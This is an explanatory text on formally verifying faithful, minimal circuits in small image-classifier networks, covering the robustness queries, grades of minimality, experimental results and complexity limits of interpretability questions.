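Verifiers accept one network at a time, and both properties compare two. For input robustness, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. The result is a single larger network that returns both outputs, and the verifier has to prove that they differ by at most δ. In the example, the query is

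for every x with 0.8 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0.3 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.5: −0.35 ≤ y − h₁ ≤ 0.35.

To check patching robustness, the combined network takes both a and z as inputs. The full network processes z, and extra connections carry the activations of its non-circuit units into the copy of the circuit, which processes a. Only z varies, and the program computes f(a) beforehand. A version with three branches checks both properties at once. The team gave all of these to α,β-CROWN as ordinary queries.

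### Four grades of minimality

The whole network always agrees with itself, so a useful circuit also has to be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. It has six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

XOR returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. v₂ cancels v₃, and v₄ cancels v₅, so the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its components is x₂ for all four possible inputs.

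| Grade | Requirement | Example | What the grade permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | All six components | v₆ does nothing |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | v₂ and v₃ could go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | A smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
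| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ | – |

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, introduced quasi-minimality, which a program can achieve with very few queries. The program puts the components in a line. Because the network is faithful with every component in place but not with all of them removed, the program can repeatedly halve the line to find a component whose removal, after all those before it, breaks the circuit.

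| Procedure | Queries for n components | For n = 34 | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the line | About log₂ n | 6 | Quasi-minimal |
| One pass, removing what it can | n | 34 | Quasi-minimal at some point along the way |
| Repeated passes until nothing changes | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | 595 | Locally minimal |
| Testing every group of components | Up to about 2ⁿ | 17 billion | Cardinally minimal |

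One pass was enough to find a minimal set of pixels because fixing an extra pixel can never break the guarantee. It isn't always enough for circuits, because adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. In the toy network, v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂. If adding components never made a faithful circuit unfaithful, a single pass would give a subset-minimal circuit.

Under the same condition, a program can also find the smallest faithful circuit without trying every circuit. It looks for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. Suppose the blocking sets found so far are {a}, {b, c} and {b, d}. The smallest set that includes a member of each is {a, b}, so no faithful circuit has fewer than two components. If the verifier then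 proves that {a, b} is faithful, it is a smallest circuit. The search can start with small groups, and stopping it early still gives a lower limit on the circuit's size.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if a circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region contains the input region, and the units can reach together any combination of activations they can reach separately. Even the four-unit network violates the last requirement over the whole square, because h₁ and h₂ can each output 1 but never on the same input. The claims about minimality are therefore less secure than the claims about faithfulness, which the verifier checks directly.

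### Results on small image networks

The experiments used four networks. Three are classifiers, one each for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. The components were the 34 neurons in the digit network and the filters in the other three. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern everywhere in the image. Each circuit had to work for three images and for all images within ε of them. In the classification tasks, the three images were of the same class.

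For comparison, the team ran the same one-pass procedure but tested each removal only on the three images themselves. The verifier then checked whether the resulting circuits were input-robust.

| Network | Components | ε | Size, tested on images | Share input-robust | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.010 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
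| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits are all robust because the program removes a component only when the verifier proves that the circuit stays robust without it. Robustness required only about one to three extra components on average. The main drawback is that certification takes longer than testing on the images alone, which took about a third of a second or less.

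The results for patching robustness were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by ordinary ablation, with zeros or average activations, passed the check. The certified circuits were about the same size as these, and slightly smaller on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, they took 90 minutes to find and contained 65.6 of the 72 filters on average, so they explain little even if they are faithful.

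Larger regions also required larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 0.05 on MNIST, none of the circuits tested only on images were input-robust, and the certified ones grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. In TaxiNet, an ε of 0.01 already required almost all eight filters.

In a separate experiment on MNIST, the team searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of queries per image. Some circuits from the one-pass procedure matched the lower limit on size. The halving procedure was the fastest but left larger circuits.

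### How hard explanation questions are

Better verifiers will speed up these searches, but some explanation questions are hard in principle. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes an imagined journal that uses a model to reject papers. A rejected author might ask what smallest change would get the paper accepted, which of its features were enough for rejection, or how many possible papers with certain features the model accepts.

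The paper works out how hard such questions are to answer for three kinds of model that take only yes-or-no inputs. "Fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Decision trees and similar diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k features alter the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
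| Are these features enough to guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Are any k features enough to guarantee it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get a "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a ReLU network, the second question is a verifier query. It is coNP-complete, so a counterexample lets someone check a "no" answer quickly. The third question is harder because someone who guesses the right k features still needs a verifier query to confirm them. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard even if a computer could solve every NP problem instantly. They believe the counting problems in #P are harder still.

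The third question is easy for a linear model because each feature contributes separately. Suppose a model outputs "yes" if 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ is at least 4, and all three features are 1. Fixing x₁ alone guarantees the answer, since the sum can't fall below 5. In general, one can rank the features by how much they support the decision and take the top k. In a neural network, a feature's effect depends on the others, so no such ranking works.

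Barceló and colleagues propose calling one class of models more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. By this standard, linear models and decision trees are generally more interpretable than neural networks, as most people would expect. Whether linear models or decision trees are more interpretable depends on the question. Under some technical assumptions, networks with 6 layers are also more interpretable than networks with 36 on the first question.

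The standard measures how much work a computer has to do, not how easily a person can follow the result. A linear model with a million weights would do well, although nobody could keep all the weights in mind. The paper acknowledges that most definitions of interpretability involve people, and presents its own as a formal counterpart to common beliefs. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from explanations of single decisions to explanations of whole models.

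Finding circuits is no easier, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the problem are intractable for ordinary multilayer networks, even if an approximate answer would do. All of these results concern the worst case, but they mean that no general method can be guaranteed to find the smallest circuit quickly, unless widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong. Quasi-minimal circuits avoid the problem because they only have to meet a much weaker condition.

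Barceló and colleagues also considered it a weakness to have to choose a few questions in advance, and called for a more general approach. In 2021 Marcelo Arenas and others, including three of the same researchers, proposed a formal language for explanation questions, based on first-order logic. Its users can write their own questions by combining phrases such as "for every input" and "there is an input", instead of needing a new method for each question. Questions in such a language are exact, but they can still take a long time to answer.

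### Agreement with the network is not the whole explanation

The tolerance in a certificate can allow a large disagreement between the circuit and the network. In their main experiments on classifiers, Hadad and colleagues compared only the score of the correct label, with a tolerance of δ = 2 for the digits. Suppose the network gives the correct label a score of 6 and another label 5. A circuit that gives them 4.5 and 9 would pass, although it chooses the wrong label. The team also tried a requirement closer to what most people would mean by agreement, under which the correct label had to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up.

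Patching robustness has a similar weakness. If the region is so small that the network's output barely changes within it, even an empty circuit passes, because every unit takes its activation from a nearby input. This happened once in the blocking-set experiment, and the team left that case out of its results. The test finds the components needed to keep the output steady when the others vary within the region, so it can miss components that matter for recognising the digit if they behave almost identically for all the nearby images.

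The choice of region also limits what a user can conclude. A certificate for three images of a "7" and their close neighbours doesn't cover a "7" in different handwriting, and another three images may need a different circuit. Explaining how the network recognises a "7" in general would require a region containing every image of a "7", and nobody knows how to specify one.

Several different explanations can agree exactly with a network on every input. In the toy network, v₁ computes x₂ directly, while v₂ and v₄ together compute it by cancelling x₁. Both circuits are faithful and subset-minimal, but they describe different mechanisms. Choosing the smaller one is a convention, and the certificate is no evidence that it describes the network better.

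A person still has to work out what the circuit's components do. For one photograph of a bird, the certified circuit included a first-layer filter that was missing from the circuit tested only on images. Hadad and colleagues studied pictures of the filters' activations and noticed that this filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where an adversarial change was concentrated. They suggested that it might help stabilise the network's response there. The verifier had proved that the circuit stayed within δ throughout the region, but the suggestion about the filter came from looking at the pictures.
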